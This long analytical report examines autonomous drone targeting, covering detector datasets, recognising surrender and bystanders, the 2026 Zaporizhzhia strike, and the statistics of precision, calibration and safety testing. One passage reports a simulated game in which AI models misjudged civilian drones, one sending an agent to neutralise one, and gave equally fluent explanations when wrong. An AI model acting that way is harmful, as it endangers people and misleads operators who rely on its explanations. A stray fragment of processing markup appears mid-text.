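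Software might look for weapons instead. *Confidence Aware SSD Ensemble with Weighted Boxes Fusion for Weapon Detection* (2025) used 15,251 images: 5,080 of guns, 5,101 of heavier weapons such as rifles, and 5,070 of knives. These counts add up to the total, so every image shows a weapon. A test on such images cannot measure how often the detector would report a gun when a person is unarmed.

*A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) addresses part of this problem. Its training set includes pictures of people holding phones, wallets, banknotes and cards, with no objects labelled, so the detector is penalised for reporting a weapon in them. The same method could work for hoes, pipes and fishing rods if developers thought to include them and collected pictures taken from a drone's height. Surveillance research mostly uses much closer views. For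 *DEF-YOLO* (2025), 25 volunteers hid knives, cleavers, scissors and guns under their clothes in front of a thermal security camera, producing about 6,000 images. These images are useful for guarding an entrance but of little use for spotting weapons in a field from 100 metres up.

Vision-language models, which answer questions about a picture in words, might be better suited to the task because they can describe a whole scene. For example, a good one might report that two men are loading hay. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) used such models to find out when ordinary classifiers fail. Three of its four datasets show military vehicles, including 289 images cut from three public videos from Ukraine, and the fourth shows dog breeds, so the results do not carry over to judging people.

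A simulated game in *Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (2026) is a closer parallel, because models had to tell civilian drones from hostile ones. Given a picture of a white quadcopter, Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled it civilian, citing the camera housing. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled it hostile, citing the propeller guards, and GPT-5 Nano sent an agent to neutralise it. Claude then mistook another of the three civilian drones for a hostile one, and every model made at least one such mistake. The explanations were equally fluent whether the answer was right or wrong, so an operator could not have used them to spot the errors. All three models are small. Larger ones may do better, but a cheap drone could not carry them.

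No published aerial test seems to measure how often software confuses soldiers and civilians when both are in the same scene. Armies or companies may have run such tests privately. Anyone building one would first need to know who each person in the images really was, because the people labelling the images face the same ambiguity as the software.

### Recognising surrender and wounds

The protocol protects anyone who is recognised as hors de combat or who, "in the circumstances, should be recognized" as such. Rule 47 in Henckaerts mentions only those who are recognised so, read literally, it would protect nobody from a weapon that cannot recognise surrender. The protocol's wording makes it harder for a designer to avoid the rule by leaving surrender detection out of the software. Lawyers could still disagree about whether the "circumstances" include the weapon's limits or only what a soldier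 in the same place would have seen.

According to a legal commentary quoted by the Case Matrix Network, the protection for people who surrender is meant to cover the time between laying down their arms and coming into the enemy's power, before they have prisoner-of-war status. A soldier who surrenders to a drone could spend a long time in that interval, because the drone cannot take him prisoner and other drones may arrive before any soldiers do.

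*Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) describes recognising protective symbols, basic signs of surrender and possibly people hors de combat as problems that range from easy to difficult, "but not impossible". It demonstrates one of the easy ones, using an ordinary detector to find the red crosses on the tents and trucks of a mobile military hospital. A red cross has a standard shape and colour so that people can see it from far away, but surrender has no standard form. A soldier may raise his hands, wave a shirt, kneel or drop his rifle, and each of these can resemble something else for a second or two.

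*A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) points out that most protected people carry no symbol. A weapon would have to infer their status from their condition and situation, using ordinary or infrared images. It would have to tell a wounded man from a soldier lying in ambush, when both are lying still on the ground. Some wounded soldiers are not protected, since a man with a bandaged arm can still fight. Even software that detected injuries perfectly would therefore need to judge whether the person could defend himself.

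The protocol forbids soldiers to kill, injure or capture an enemy by feigning surrender or wounds, but designers will expect some to try. Designers could make the software wait for stronger evidence, such as hands that stay up for three seconds. A drone at 100 kilometres an hour covers 83 metres in that time, so a soldier who raised his hands when the drone was 80 metres away would die before the three seconds were up. A shorter wait would reduce that risk but make surrender easier to fake.

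*How AI Is Eroding the Norms of War*, a commentary from AI Frontiers, refers to reports that wounded soldiers have been sent forward to draw fire and reveal Ukrainian positions. It predicts that faster automated targeting would increase the pressure to use them this way. This suggests that a weapon's behaviour towards the wounded could affect how their own commanders treat them.

There also appears to be no published test of whether software can recognise surrender from the air. When the BBC asked about soldiers who want to give up, Ukraine's deputy defence minister, Yuriy Myronenko, said a human should take the final decision, although AI would make it "easier to decide".

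### People outside the picture

To protect bystanders, software only has to detect that a person is there, which is much easier than telling soldiers from civilians. Designers could program a weapon to break off its attack whenever a person appears near the target.

The rule would make the weapon spare many lawful targets, because soldiers drive, load and guard army trucks. The enemy could also protect a truck by standing a mannequin next to it. The protocol forbids armies to use real civilians as shields, but if an army does so anyway, the attacker still has a duty to protect those civilians.

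The rule also works only for people the camera can see. If the camera points straight at the target, it covers a distance of

distance to target × tan(half the field of view)

on each side. The covered strip narrows as the drone approaches. Take a camera with a 30-degree view and suppose, for illustration, that flying fragments endanger people within 30 metres of the target. From 500 metres away, the camera covers 134 metres on each side. From 112 metres it covers exactly 30, and from then on some of the people in danger are outside the picture. A 60-degree camera covers the whole danger zone until the drone is 52 metres away, but every person in its image is less than half as wide. Software can remember people whom it saw earlier, though it has no way to know about those who arrive after the edge of the picture has moved past them.

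Drone cameras, including ordinary thermal ones, cannot see people behind a brick wall. Someone has to estimate before the launch how many people are likely to be indoors, using reconnaissance, the time of day or reports of an evacuation. These estimates go out of date, and Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation that publishes guidance on the law of war, writes that warring parties cannot rely exclusively on earlier estimates of civilian harm and must take account of changes on the ground.

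The protocol also requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if "it becomes apparent" that the target is not military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. The text leaves unclear what this requires when nobody is watching. The separate duty to take constant care to spare civilians counts against the reading that nothing can become apparent to an absent operator, because the decision to send a weapon that nobody can recall is itself part of the attack. That reading would also let an army avoid the duty to cancel by removing the weapon's radio.

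Lock-on guidance has a similar problem, and it might also select the wrong vehicle. A Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex explains in Telegraph India's *‘No way without AI’* that his guidance software has a memory of cars, motorcycles and other objects. If he places the mark from two or three kilometres away, the software adjusts to the car by itself. That helps when there is only one car. If a second car has stopped nearby, the software might settle on the wrong one, because the pilot marks a spot on the screen and the software then selects the vehicle.

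### A truck on a village street

This invented example uses realistic distances. A drone with the 30-degree camera flies at 100 kilometres an hour towards a truck on a street that runs across its line of flight. It starts its attack at 500 metres, the distance at which The Fourth Law's module takes over from the pilot, according to NPR. The software needs half a second to react, and the drone can accelerate sideways at 10 metres per second squared. To pass 20 metres to one side of the truck, it has to turn for √(2 × 20 ÷ 10) = 2 seconds. The last chance to turn away therefore comes 2.5 seconds before impact, about 70 metres from the truck.

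| Time to impact | Distance | What happens | What the software would have to notice | Can it turn away? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | Not launched | Reconnaissance shows an army truck and an empty street | Nothing yet; people decide | Yes, people can cancel |
| 18 s | 500 m | Two figures are loading a truck | Whether this is the army truck, and who the figures are | Yes |
| 11 s | 300 m | The driver hears the drone, climbs out and raises his hands | That he is surrendering | Yes |
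| 4 s | 110 m | A woman opens a gate 25 m from the truck | That a person has entered the danger zone | Yes |
| 3.4 s | 93 m | The edge of the picture moves past her | That she is still there, out of view | Yes |
| 2.5 s | 70 m | She keeps walking towards the truck | That this is the last chance | Only just |
| 1 s | 28 m | A child comes round the back of the truck | That this is a child | No |

At the start, each of the two figures is about one pixel wide. The software could only guess that they are people, and it could not tell whether they are soldiers with crates or villagers with furniture. A pilot using lock-on guidance would have judged the truck and the street before the attack began, whereas under autonomous targeting nobody had looked at the street for 20 minutes.

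The driver poses a legal problem as well as a technical one. His surrender protects him, but an army truck is still a military objective. The protocol forbids making him the object of attack, but its proportionality rule covers only harm to civilians and civilian objects, so the protocol has no formula for weighing his life against the truck. A pilot who saw him might wait until he had walked away. The software could also wait, if its designers had provided for that and the drone had enough battery left to circle.

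The woman is visible for about 0.6 seconds before the camera's view narrows and she is out of frame. At 30 frames a second, the software has about 19 frames to detect someone about five pixels wide. After that, it must either treat her as still nearby or stop accounting for her.

By the size convention that Liezenga and colleagues used, a standing adult seen from the side counts as a small object until the drone is 34 metres away, 1.2 seconds before impact. In this example, the software starts to get a good view of people, including the child, more than a second after the last moment when it could still spare them.

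A slower approach helps. At 50 kilometres an hour, the turn still takes 2.5 seconds, but the last chance to turn away comes at 35 metres, roughly where an adult stops being small in the image. However, soldiers near the truck then have 36 seconds instead of 18 to shoot the drone down over the last 500 metres. A second, wider camera would keep the woman in view for longer, but it would add weight and require more computing.

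The drone also needs somewhere safe to go after it turns away, because it is still carrying its explosive. On a village street, it could hit a house or garden instead of the truck. Unless it can climb away, disarm itself or reach open ground that someone chose in advance, breaking off the attack may only endanger different people.

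## What has happened when such weapons were used?

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city close to the front. According to Ukrainian investigators, people had chosen the station and software was to choose the exact point to hit. This attack has more public evidence than any other of its kind, but nearly all of it comes from the Ukrainian side. Most later accounts draw on the main investigation, which The New York Times published on 24 August, so a claim repeated by several outlets may have a single source.

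### The strike on the petrol station

Three days before the attack, the defence adviser Serhii Beskrestnov wrote on Facebook that Russia had begun using an autonomous, AI-equipped version of the Molniya on a large scale in Zaporizhzhia. According to the Ukrainian news site DSnews, he warned that drone detectors, which pick up radio signals, no longer helped.

The regional governor said in a statement on Censor.net that Russian forces started attacking petrol stations in the city on the morning of 6 July, and that one of those strikes injured three people. The fatal drone flew in a group of about six. Hindustan Times reports that operators launched them towards a station 14 kilometres from the front line, and that the software was to pick the final aim point on arrival, most likely the station's propane tanks. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians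 in Ukraine* says the drone failed to clear an apartment building before reaching the station, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below.

Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, was trying to run away as the drone came in, according to *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, a report in the Polish daily Rzeczpospolita. She died in hospital. The blast also killed Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

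In its first statement, relayed by RegioNews, the regional administration said that a drone had hit the station grounds and damaged cars there, killing two people and wounding nine, including an eight-year-old boy. It did not mention a building or AI. The two versions are compatible if the building stands right beside the station, as Rzeczpospolita describes it, because the blast could have reached the cars from there. But the claim that the drone failed to avoid a building rests on the later investigation.

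### What investigators found in the wreckage

Ukrainian specialists recovered several Molniyas from attacks on the city, some of them unexploded and largely intact. Several findings suggest that the Molniyas chose their own aim points, but most have another possible explanation.

| Finding | What it supports | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| No antennas, and no radio signals from the group | Nobody was steering by radio | The drone was following a stored route |
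| A camera and an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer costing a few hundred dollars | The drone could recognise objects in flight | The computer was only navigating |
| Stored pictures of the terrain | The drone could find its way without satellite navigation | These pictures concern the route, whoever chose the target |
| Code listing the kinds of object to attack | The software could choose an aim point | The drone may not have used this function on the fatal flight |

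A drone steered through a fibre-optic cable also emits no radio signals, but it trails the cable behind it, and none of the reports mentions a cable.

The code is the strongest evidence that the drone could do more than fly to stored coordinates, because a drone limited to that doesn't need a list of objects. Investigators could read the code because the computers were unencrypted, but it only shows what the weapon could do. To establish what it did in its last seconds, they would need a record of the objects it detected and the steering commands that followed. The published accounts don't mention one.

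The link between the code and the fatal drone is also less direct than the headlines suggest. Ukrainian officials showed reporters the wreckage of two drones with Nvidia modules, but Meduza points out that the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, writes that the modules came from other drones, whereas Tom's Hardware reports that investigators also examined modules from this attack. Readers therefore have to rely on the officials' account of what was on board. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules were its own, but that does not establish what their software was doing.

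According to Rzeczpospolita, Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, told the Times that the drone was pre-programmed and trained in virtual reality to track particular objects. If he is right, the developers relied at least partly on simulated scenes, so domain shift is another possible source of error.

### Why accounts differ on "fully autonomous"

Ruberry (2026) uses the strongest label in the headline, *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*. International Business Times describes an AI system "operating entirely on its own", but also says that people had sent the drone near the station. Outlook India is more cautious, saying that the software "appeared to use visual recognition to select the target".

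Most of this disagreement is about what counts as the target. If it was the petrol station, people chose it and the software only decided which part to hit. If it was a propane tank, the software was meant to choose it without anyone's approval. The accounts also differ on the operators' instructions. Meduza and The Insider say the operators directed the drone to a specific station, while Hindustan Times says they sent it to an area without designating a target.

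A drone restricted to the tanks at one station mainly endangers the people around that station, but one that may hit any propane tank it sees could dive at a tank in a nearby yard that the operators never considered. It is unclear from the published descriptions whether the software restricted the drone to one station.

Some press reports also omit a qualification from Kateryna Bondar's assessment. Tom's Hardware and The Insider report her as saying that this was the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians, but Rzeczpospolita reports her as saying it would be the first if the findings are confirmed. She called the Nvidia module the best evidence that Russia is experimenting with autonomous AI, which is a weaker claim than that the AI chose the aim point on 6 July.

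### The building in the way

The known failure in Zaporizhzhia was a collision with a building. Nobody has reported that the software mistook something else for a propane tank, and it may not have recognised anything before the crash.

A building between a drone and the tanks also blocks the camera's view of them, so a drone flying straight at a target it can see should have a clear path. It could still clip a corner with its wing, drift in the wind or swing wide in a turn. If none of these happened, the tanks were out of sight when the drone hit the wall, and the software was either still navigating or relying on an earlier sighting. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right without the flight path.

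To pass over a building on the way to the target, a drone has to descend more steeply than

arctan(height of the building ÷ its distance from the target).

In an invented example, a block of flats 27 metres high stands 60 metres in front of the tanks. The drone has to come down at more than 24 degrees to clear it and reach them. On a straight path at 15 degrees, it would hit the wall about 16 metres above the ground. An overhead picture of the terrain shows where the block stands but doesn't directly measure its height, so a drone that navigates by such pictures also needs height data or some way to sense obstacles ahead. There is no published information on whether the Molniya had either.

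A collision like this can kill people whom no detector classified, so even thorough tests of how well the software recognises tanks would not reveal the danger. But better obstacle avoidance would not necessarily have saved lives on 6 July. If the drone had worked as its operators apparently intended, it would have exploded among propane tanks at a petrol station with cars and people nearby. None of the accounts says that the station served the army. People chose the station as the target, and that choice put civilians at risk.

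### Nets and plastic sheets

Tom's Hardware reports that Zaporizhzhia's defences now include roughly 240 miles (390 kilometres) of anti-drone netting. Rzeczpospolita says the netting hangs over roads, where it can catch a drone regardless of what the drone's software has recognised.

People have also set up plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. A bare tank is usually a smooth cylinder with rounded ends. The sheets cover parts of that outline and add straight edges and corners, so a detector trained on pictures of bare tanks may not recognise the tank.

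No one has published a test of the sheets, and they only help if the Ukrainian explanation of the attacks is correct, because a drone that flies to stored coordinates will reach the tanks whatever they look like. If a drone searches for tanks and finds none, it still has to come down somewhere, and the reports don't describe what the Molniya's software does in that case. It might choose another object on its list. Rzeczpospolita, citing local services, names fuel dispensers among the targets of these attacks, and people stand next to those while they fill up. Russian developers could also retrain the software once they had pictures of the sheeted tanks.

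On 9 July a drone set fire to another petrol station in the city and killed one person, according to RegioNews, which does not report how the drone found its target. Beskrestnov later said that Ukraine was detecting dozens of such Molniyas a day in the Zaporizhzhia sector, according to UA.News' *Russia is using drones capable of autonomously locating targets*. He also said that a drone from Crimea had found a specific target in a Ukrainian port by itself, but gave no evidence for how it had done so.

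### The Lancet that hit a pile of debris

The Lancet-3, an earlier Russian loitering munition, failed in a different way. It was the first drone on which Russian forces used machine vision, from mid to late 2023. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes combat footage, published in late January 2024, in which a Lancet-3 locks on to an armoured vehicle, then turns aside at the last moment and hits a pile of debris.

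This was most likely lock-on guidance, since the Institute says drones with machine vision still depended on people to identify targets at the time. The choice of target was sound and the drone reached the area, but the software lost the vehicle at the end. Its tracker may have shifted to the debris as the vehicle grew and changed shape in the picture, although the footage alone cannot rule out a mechanical fault. Autonomous targeting can fail in the same way, because the software still has to track its chosen target until impact.

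Other footage suggests that Lancets hit artillery and rocket launchers. None of it shows them attacking camouflaged targets, and in February 2024 Western experts questioned whether the drone could reliably recognise objects at all.

Ukrainian manufacturers had similar trouble. One who had been testing machine vision for almost two years called it "raw" in May 2025 and said it had problems with moving targets. He also said cameras on first-person-view drones could not recognise targets at 500 metres, half the average range that CSIS had published two months earlier. The two figures may describe different aircraft, because the same manufacturer found that terminal guidance normally worked on longer-range fixed-wing drones.

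### The V2U

The V2U has been in combat since February 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, so Russia had been using it for more than a year before the Zaporizhzhia strike. Ukraine's military intelligence agency took one apart and found a Jetson Orin mounted on a Chinese circuit board. International Business Times reports that the agency concluded the drone navigates by comparing its camera's view with stored photographs of the ground.

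The Institute for the Study of War describes a very similar aircraft without naming it. A Ukrainian electronic warfare expert observed six of them flying as a swarm on 18 May 2025, with wings in different colours so that the drones could recognise one another. The aircraft carries a 3-kilogram warhead, a Jetson module and a laser rangefinder, and can fly up to 80 kilometres. It reportedly detects, classifies and selects targets itself, without needing an operator to authorise the strike.

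Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 of these drones a day, in groups of two to six. At that rate, it would launch 900 to 1,500 a month. There is no public count of what they hit, how many crashed, or how often they attacked non-military targets. The Institute still judged that neither side was using AI drones at scale, and described these flights as tests.

Ukraine has also reported Jetson Orin modules in an upgraded Shahed attack drone and in the S-71M cruise missile. The same computer can handle navigation while people choose the target in advance, so its presence doesn't make these weapons autonomous in the same sense as the V2U.

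### Ukraine's own tests

Ukraine recently tested a fully autonomous system against fuel depots and military equipment in occupied Crimea, the former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov told The New York Times. According to Rzeczpospolita, he said no civilians died in these tests. Independent investigators would struggle to check this because Russia controls the territory. If the drones had no radio link, even the Ukrainians who launched them would need another source, such as satellite pictures or reconnaissance flights, to learn what the drones had hit.

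Fedorov also said that Ukrainian quadcopters had killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024, Tom's Hardware reports. Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told New Scientist about a test near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar roughly two years earlier. According to 24 Kanal, a Ukrainian news channel, the testers sent ten quadcopters to a set area, where they switched to a mode called "Terminator" and attacked whatever they found. The testers had no video from the drones and no contact with them. Pilots later flew ordinary drones over the area and reported "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

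Obozrevatel notes that Kokhanovskyi was not present. The testers inferred from the later flights that the autonomous drones had killed the soldiers, but this was near Bakhmut, where artillery or another unit's drones could also have killed them. Pictures taken just before the launch would have helped to rule out older damage, but none of the reports mentions any. If one drone struck each soldier and one struck the truck, about seven of the ten drones are unaccounted for. They may have missed, crashed or hit something the pilots didn't notice.

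The test did not show whether the software could tell soldiers from civilians, because its instructions were to attack anything in the area. UNIAN, relaying an Ars Technica article, warns of the risk of hitting civilians or Ukrainian troops and says nobody knows how well the quadcopters chose targets compared with human pilots. The test was reportedly not repeated because Ukrainian rules require a person to make the final decision.

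Fedorov and Kokhanovskyi may be describing the same event. The dates roughly match, both men mention quadcopters, and neither account names the unit. Until someone publishes more details, it is safer to count the two accounts as one reported test than as two confirmed ones.

### What a handful of cases can establish

A single well-documented case can refute a claim that something never happens. If the Ukrainian findings are correct, an army has sent a weapon into a city to pick its own aim point, so such use is no longer speculative. Developers can also use individual failures to decide what to test. The Lancet footage is a reason to test tracking right up to impact, and the Zaporizhzhia crash is a reason to test flight among buildings.

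Cases like these cannot show how often such weapons fail, because neither side has published how many drones it launched and what became of each. Suppose an army launches 200 autonomous drones and publishes ten videos of direct hits. It could have published the same videos whether 150 drones hit their targets or only ten did. The enemy, meanwhile, has good reason to publicise a drone that kills civilians, whether it was the only one to go astray or one of twenty.

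The wreckage is a skewed sample too. A drone that explodes usually destroys much of its own computer, so investigators learn most from those that failed to detonate. These may come from an early batch or carry different software. Investigators may never see wrecks that fall in fields or behind enemy lines. Once Russia encrypts its modules, Ukraine will lose the kind of evidence the Zaporizhzhia case depends on.

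Even with the wreckage, it is hard to determine why a drone hit a particular target. Truth Hounds' *Killzone* (2025), a human-rights study of Russian drone attacks along the Dnipro, collects signs that help investigators distinguish a controlled attack from one in which the operator had lost control. It treats these signs as additional data, not sufficient proof of intent. If a drone hits a bus, a pilot may have aimed at it, a pilot may have lost the link, or, with autonomous targeting, software may have misclassified the bus as an army truck. The damage to the bus could look the same in all three cases.

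Official totals of successful strikes don't show how often the drones succeed. Ukraine's successful AI-guided strikes rose tenfold, but if it also launched ten times as many of these drones, their success rate did not change.

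## How few errors are few enough, and how could that be shown?

A commander could not work out what share of strikes would hit military vehicles just from knowing exactly how often a detector accepts real targets and how often it accepts other things. That share, the precision, also depends on the base rate, which is the share of real targets among all the objects the weapon looks at.

### One detector on three roads

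In this example with invented figures, a detector accepts 95 per cent of military vehicles, 2 per cent of civilian vehicles and 80 per cent of decoys. It looks at 1,000 objects on each of three roads.

| Road | Military accepted | Civilian accepted | Decoys accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 military, 500 civilian | 475 | 10 | 0 | 98% |
| 10 military, 990 civilian | 9.5 | 19.8 | 0 | 32% |
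| 10 military, 940 civilian, 50 decoys | 9.5 | 18.8 | 40 | 14% |

Write s for the share of real targets that the detector accepts, q for the share of everything else that it accepts, and π for the base rate. Then

precision = sπ ÷ (sπ + q(1 − π)).

*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) applies the same formula to systems that flag suspects in large populations. Their precision starts to suffer once they are expected to raise about as many false alarms as true ones, and the second road is already past that point.

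A drone that destroys itself can attack only once. If it meets the vehicles on the second road in random order and dives at the first one it identifies as a target, it has a 68 per cent chance of hitting a civilian vehicle. On the third road precision is lower, but the chance of hitting a civilian vehicle is 28 per cent because most of the drones hit decoys. That helps civilians only if the attacker doesn't send more drones to replace the wasted ones.

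To reach 99 per cent precision on the second road, the detector could accept no more than about one civilian vehicle in 10,000, about 200 times fewer than it does now. Commanders can also raise precision by searching only where most vehicles are military, but then they need to know what share of the vehicles there are military, and that share changes when civilians return or the enemy hides its trucks.

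### When a strike is worth the risk

Let p be the probability that an object is a real target, B the benefit of a rightful strike and H the harm of a wrongful one, in the same units. The expected result of striking is pB − (1 − p)H. If holding fire counts as zero, striking is better only when

p > H ÷ (H + B).

The threshold is 0.5 if H equals B, 0.9 if H is 9 times B, and 0.99 if H is 99 times B. B has to include the harm a real target would go on to do if the weapon did not strike it.

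No experiment can determine H, the harm assigned to a wrongful strike. Setting it at 99 times B, the benefit of a rightful strike, means that one wrongful strike exactly cancels out 99 rightful ones. Whether that ratio is acceptable when the wrongful strike hits a family in a van is a moral and legal judgement. H also needs more than one value, since hitting a plywood howitzer in an empty field mostly wastes a drone. The treaty presumption that a person whose status is in doubt is a civilian does not weaken as the target becomes more valuable, so with a large enough B, the formula could permit a strike that the law forbids.

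The rule applies to each object separately, so high average precision is not enough. If weapons attack 90 tanks identified with certainty and ten trucks that each have a 0.9 probability of being valid targets, the expected precision is 99 per cent, but under a 0.99 threshold the weapons should not have attacked any of the trucks.

### Why a confidence score is a poor substitute for p

The rule requires a probability, but the detector provides a confidence score. The two match only if the detector is calibrated. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives the example that predictions with a score of 0.8 should be correct about 80 per cent of the time. Developers can calibrate a detector by comparing its scores with the truth on labelled images and adjusting the scores, but the adjustment may not hold for images unlike those.

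A change in the base rate is enough to make calibrated scores wrong. Suppose developers calibrate on a set in which half the vehicles are military, so that a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that a vehicle is military. On a road where one vehicle in 100 is military, the starting odds are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1. The same image now implies odds of 9 to 99, a probability of about 8 per cent. A score of 0.99 implies 50 per cent, and a true probability of 99 per cent would require a score of 0.9999.

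Engineers who know the new base rate can make this correction if the vehicles look the same in both places. Domain shift is harder to correct because the images also change. According to *Generalization Under Scrutiny*, scores can then be too high or too low, by amounts that vary with the class and size of the object. The usual remedies need labelled images from the new conditions, and an army rarely has such images from behind enemy lines.

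In December 2021 (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2021), Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described a well-known example involving an experimental targeting model. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that the model first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. Testers then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. The model was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", but its confidence was 90 per cent. Simpson blamed the training data.

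At a true probability of 0.25, the strike rule allows a strike only if the benefit is more than three times the harm. A weapon that used the model's estimate of 0.9 would have struck even if the harm was almost nine times the benefit.

Simpson's figures were spoken and approximate, and he did not say how many images the test used. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the test cannot show which of them caused the failure. Military Times later wrote that the model scored 25 per cent "in real conditions", but Defense One describes only a test. The case is evidence that this failure can happen, but it is nearly five years old and cannot show how often current models fail.

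A shift can also produce mainly misses. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) discusses two studies of street-scene detectors. Oksuz and colleagues trained a detector on one collection of driving images and tested it on another, where most of its errors were objects it failed to find. Kuzucu and colleagues recalibrated a detector for fog, which improved its confidence scores, but the fog still made it worse at locating objects. Both teams set their thresholds on familiar images, so neither could guarantee a miss rate in the new conditions. The Air Force case shows that developers can't count on a shift causing only misses, which would at least spare civilians.

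Another approach is to lower a system's confidence when an image is unusual. *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (2026) tests this on a network that predicts from camera images whether a system will stay safe. The network's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random safe case and a random unsafe case in the right order, fell from 0.944 in familiar conditions to 0.676 in darkness, where 0.5 is guessing. The adjusted confidence was more accurate than confidence from standard calibration methods, but even in familiar conditions it differed from the true success rate by 12 percentage points on average. A weapon with this safeguard might hold its fire more often at night, but the safeguard would not improve its ability to recognise targets.

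### Objects that were not in the training data

A detector with eight classes has to assign a combine harvester to one of them or treat it as background. *Known Meets Unknown* (2025) describes an alternative, open-set recognition, as sorting images into K known classes plus an "unknown" class for everything absent from training. A weapon using this method could hold its fire whenever the answer is "unknown".

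Software is still poor at recognising when an object is of a type it wasn't trained on. The radar networks that Shaya tested mostly misidentified vehicles missing from their library as vehicles that were in it. *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification* (2026) reports on networks that had to flag as unknown a type of ship left out of training. The best methods reached an AUROC between 0.8 and 0.9. One common method runs the network many times with random parts switched off and checks how much the answers vary. It mostly scored between 0.49 and 0.52, which is no better than guessing.

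Even 0.88, the best result for tankers in one dataset, would leave many errors. If we assume that the scores for known and unknown ships followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that kept 95 per cent of the known ships would also let through about half of the unknown ones. If a filter of this quality checked every vehicle that the detector accepts on the second road, it would keep 9 of the 9.5 military vehicles and remove half of the 19.8 civilian ones. Precision would rise from 32 to 48 per cent, still far below 99.

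The filter would probably do worse than this, because the civilian vehicles that pass the detector are the ones that most resemble targets. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (Chen, Xiao and Fang, 2026) reports that many methods accept such lookalikes with high confidence, and that a stronger image network can make the problem worse. It proposes checking whether there is enough evidence for the class the software has chosen, not only whether the score is high. This substantially reduced errors on three public image collections, none of them military.

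text's source title, if any, and this title has none.
</guideline_check>

<rewritten>
Some software keeps adjusting itself to new conditions while in use. Li and Shelhamer (2026), in *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, compared four such methods on artificially degraded images. The methods struggled to recognise known classes and reject unknown ones at the same time, and some unknown objects influenced their updates. A drone that adapted this way in flight could learn from decoys, and by the time it chose a target, its software would differ from the version its makers had tested.

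Some civilian software already uses abstention. The traffic classifier in *An Open-Source Two-Stage Computer Vision Pipeline for Fine-Grained Vehicle Classification* (2026) returned "unknown" for 5.5 per cent of passenger cars and none of the commercial trucks. But the test included only ten commercial trucks, so the result for trucks is compatible with a true abstention rate as high as 26 per cent.

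### How many clean trials it takes

The same calculation applies to a weapon that makes no errors in a test. If its true error rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n.

The 3 in the rule of three is the natural logarithm of 20, 2.996, rounded up. At 95 per cent confidence, 300 error-free trials therefore support a claim that the error rate is at most 1 per cent, and 3,000 support a claim of at most 0.1 per cent. If one error occurs in the test, the 0.1 per cent claim requires about 4,700 trials instead of about 3,000.

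*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and uses it to judge safety tests of AI models. The arithmetic is the same for weapons. On the second road, where the detector may mistake at most one civilian vehicle in 10,000 for a target, testers would have to show it about 31,000 different civilian vehicles without a false alarm. Tests against tanks would not count towards that number.

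The stakes also determine how much evidence is enough. Suppose that fielding an unsafe system does 100 times as much harm as needlessly delaying a safe one, and that testers initially consider the two equally likely. Kaur calculates that a test without errors must then reduce the odds that the system is unsafe by a factor of 100. If "unsafe" means an error rate of 1 per cent and "safe" means 0.5 per cent, 915 trials without an error are enough. If both rates are ten times lower, 9,204 are needed.

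### Why 3,000 frames are not 3,000 trials

A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 3,000 in 100 seconds, but each image is so similar to the last that it adds little evidence.

Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of observations in each group and ρ measures how similar the results within a group are. Suppose testers collect 100 images on each of 30 flights, and ρ is 0.5. The design effect is 50.5, and dividing the 3,000 images by it gives the equivalent of about 59 independent trials. If there are no errors, the test supports a claim that the error rate is below about 5 per cent, rather than below 0.1 per cent. Kaur treats this division as a first approximation, but any positive correlation makes an error-free result weaker evidence.

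The flights may not be independent either. Thirty flights over one training ground in the same week share the season, the terrain and perhaps the same four trucks. Flying many identical drones past one parked truck tests their motors and cameras, but it tests the detector little more than one flight would.

### Testing against an enemy who adapts

Even independent trials measure errors only in the kinds of scene that the testers sampled. Kaur proves this with a simple case in which all the errors occur in one type of scene, which almost never appears in the test but makes up nearly all of actual use. A perfect test result then puts no upper limit on the error rate in use, unless the testers can justify an assumption that connects the test to actual use.

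In war, the enemy looks for scenes that a weapon will misjudge. If 3,000 trials show that the weapon ignores ordinary buses, the enemy can move its troops in buses. The attacker may then add buses to the target list, and the original trials would no longer test what the weapon has to do.

Testers can bring in a red team, a group that plays the enemy by building decoys, repainting trucks and trying again after each failure. The testers can't count each attempt as a separate trial, because it depends on the ones before it. Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, and a second trial needs a new team starting from scratch.

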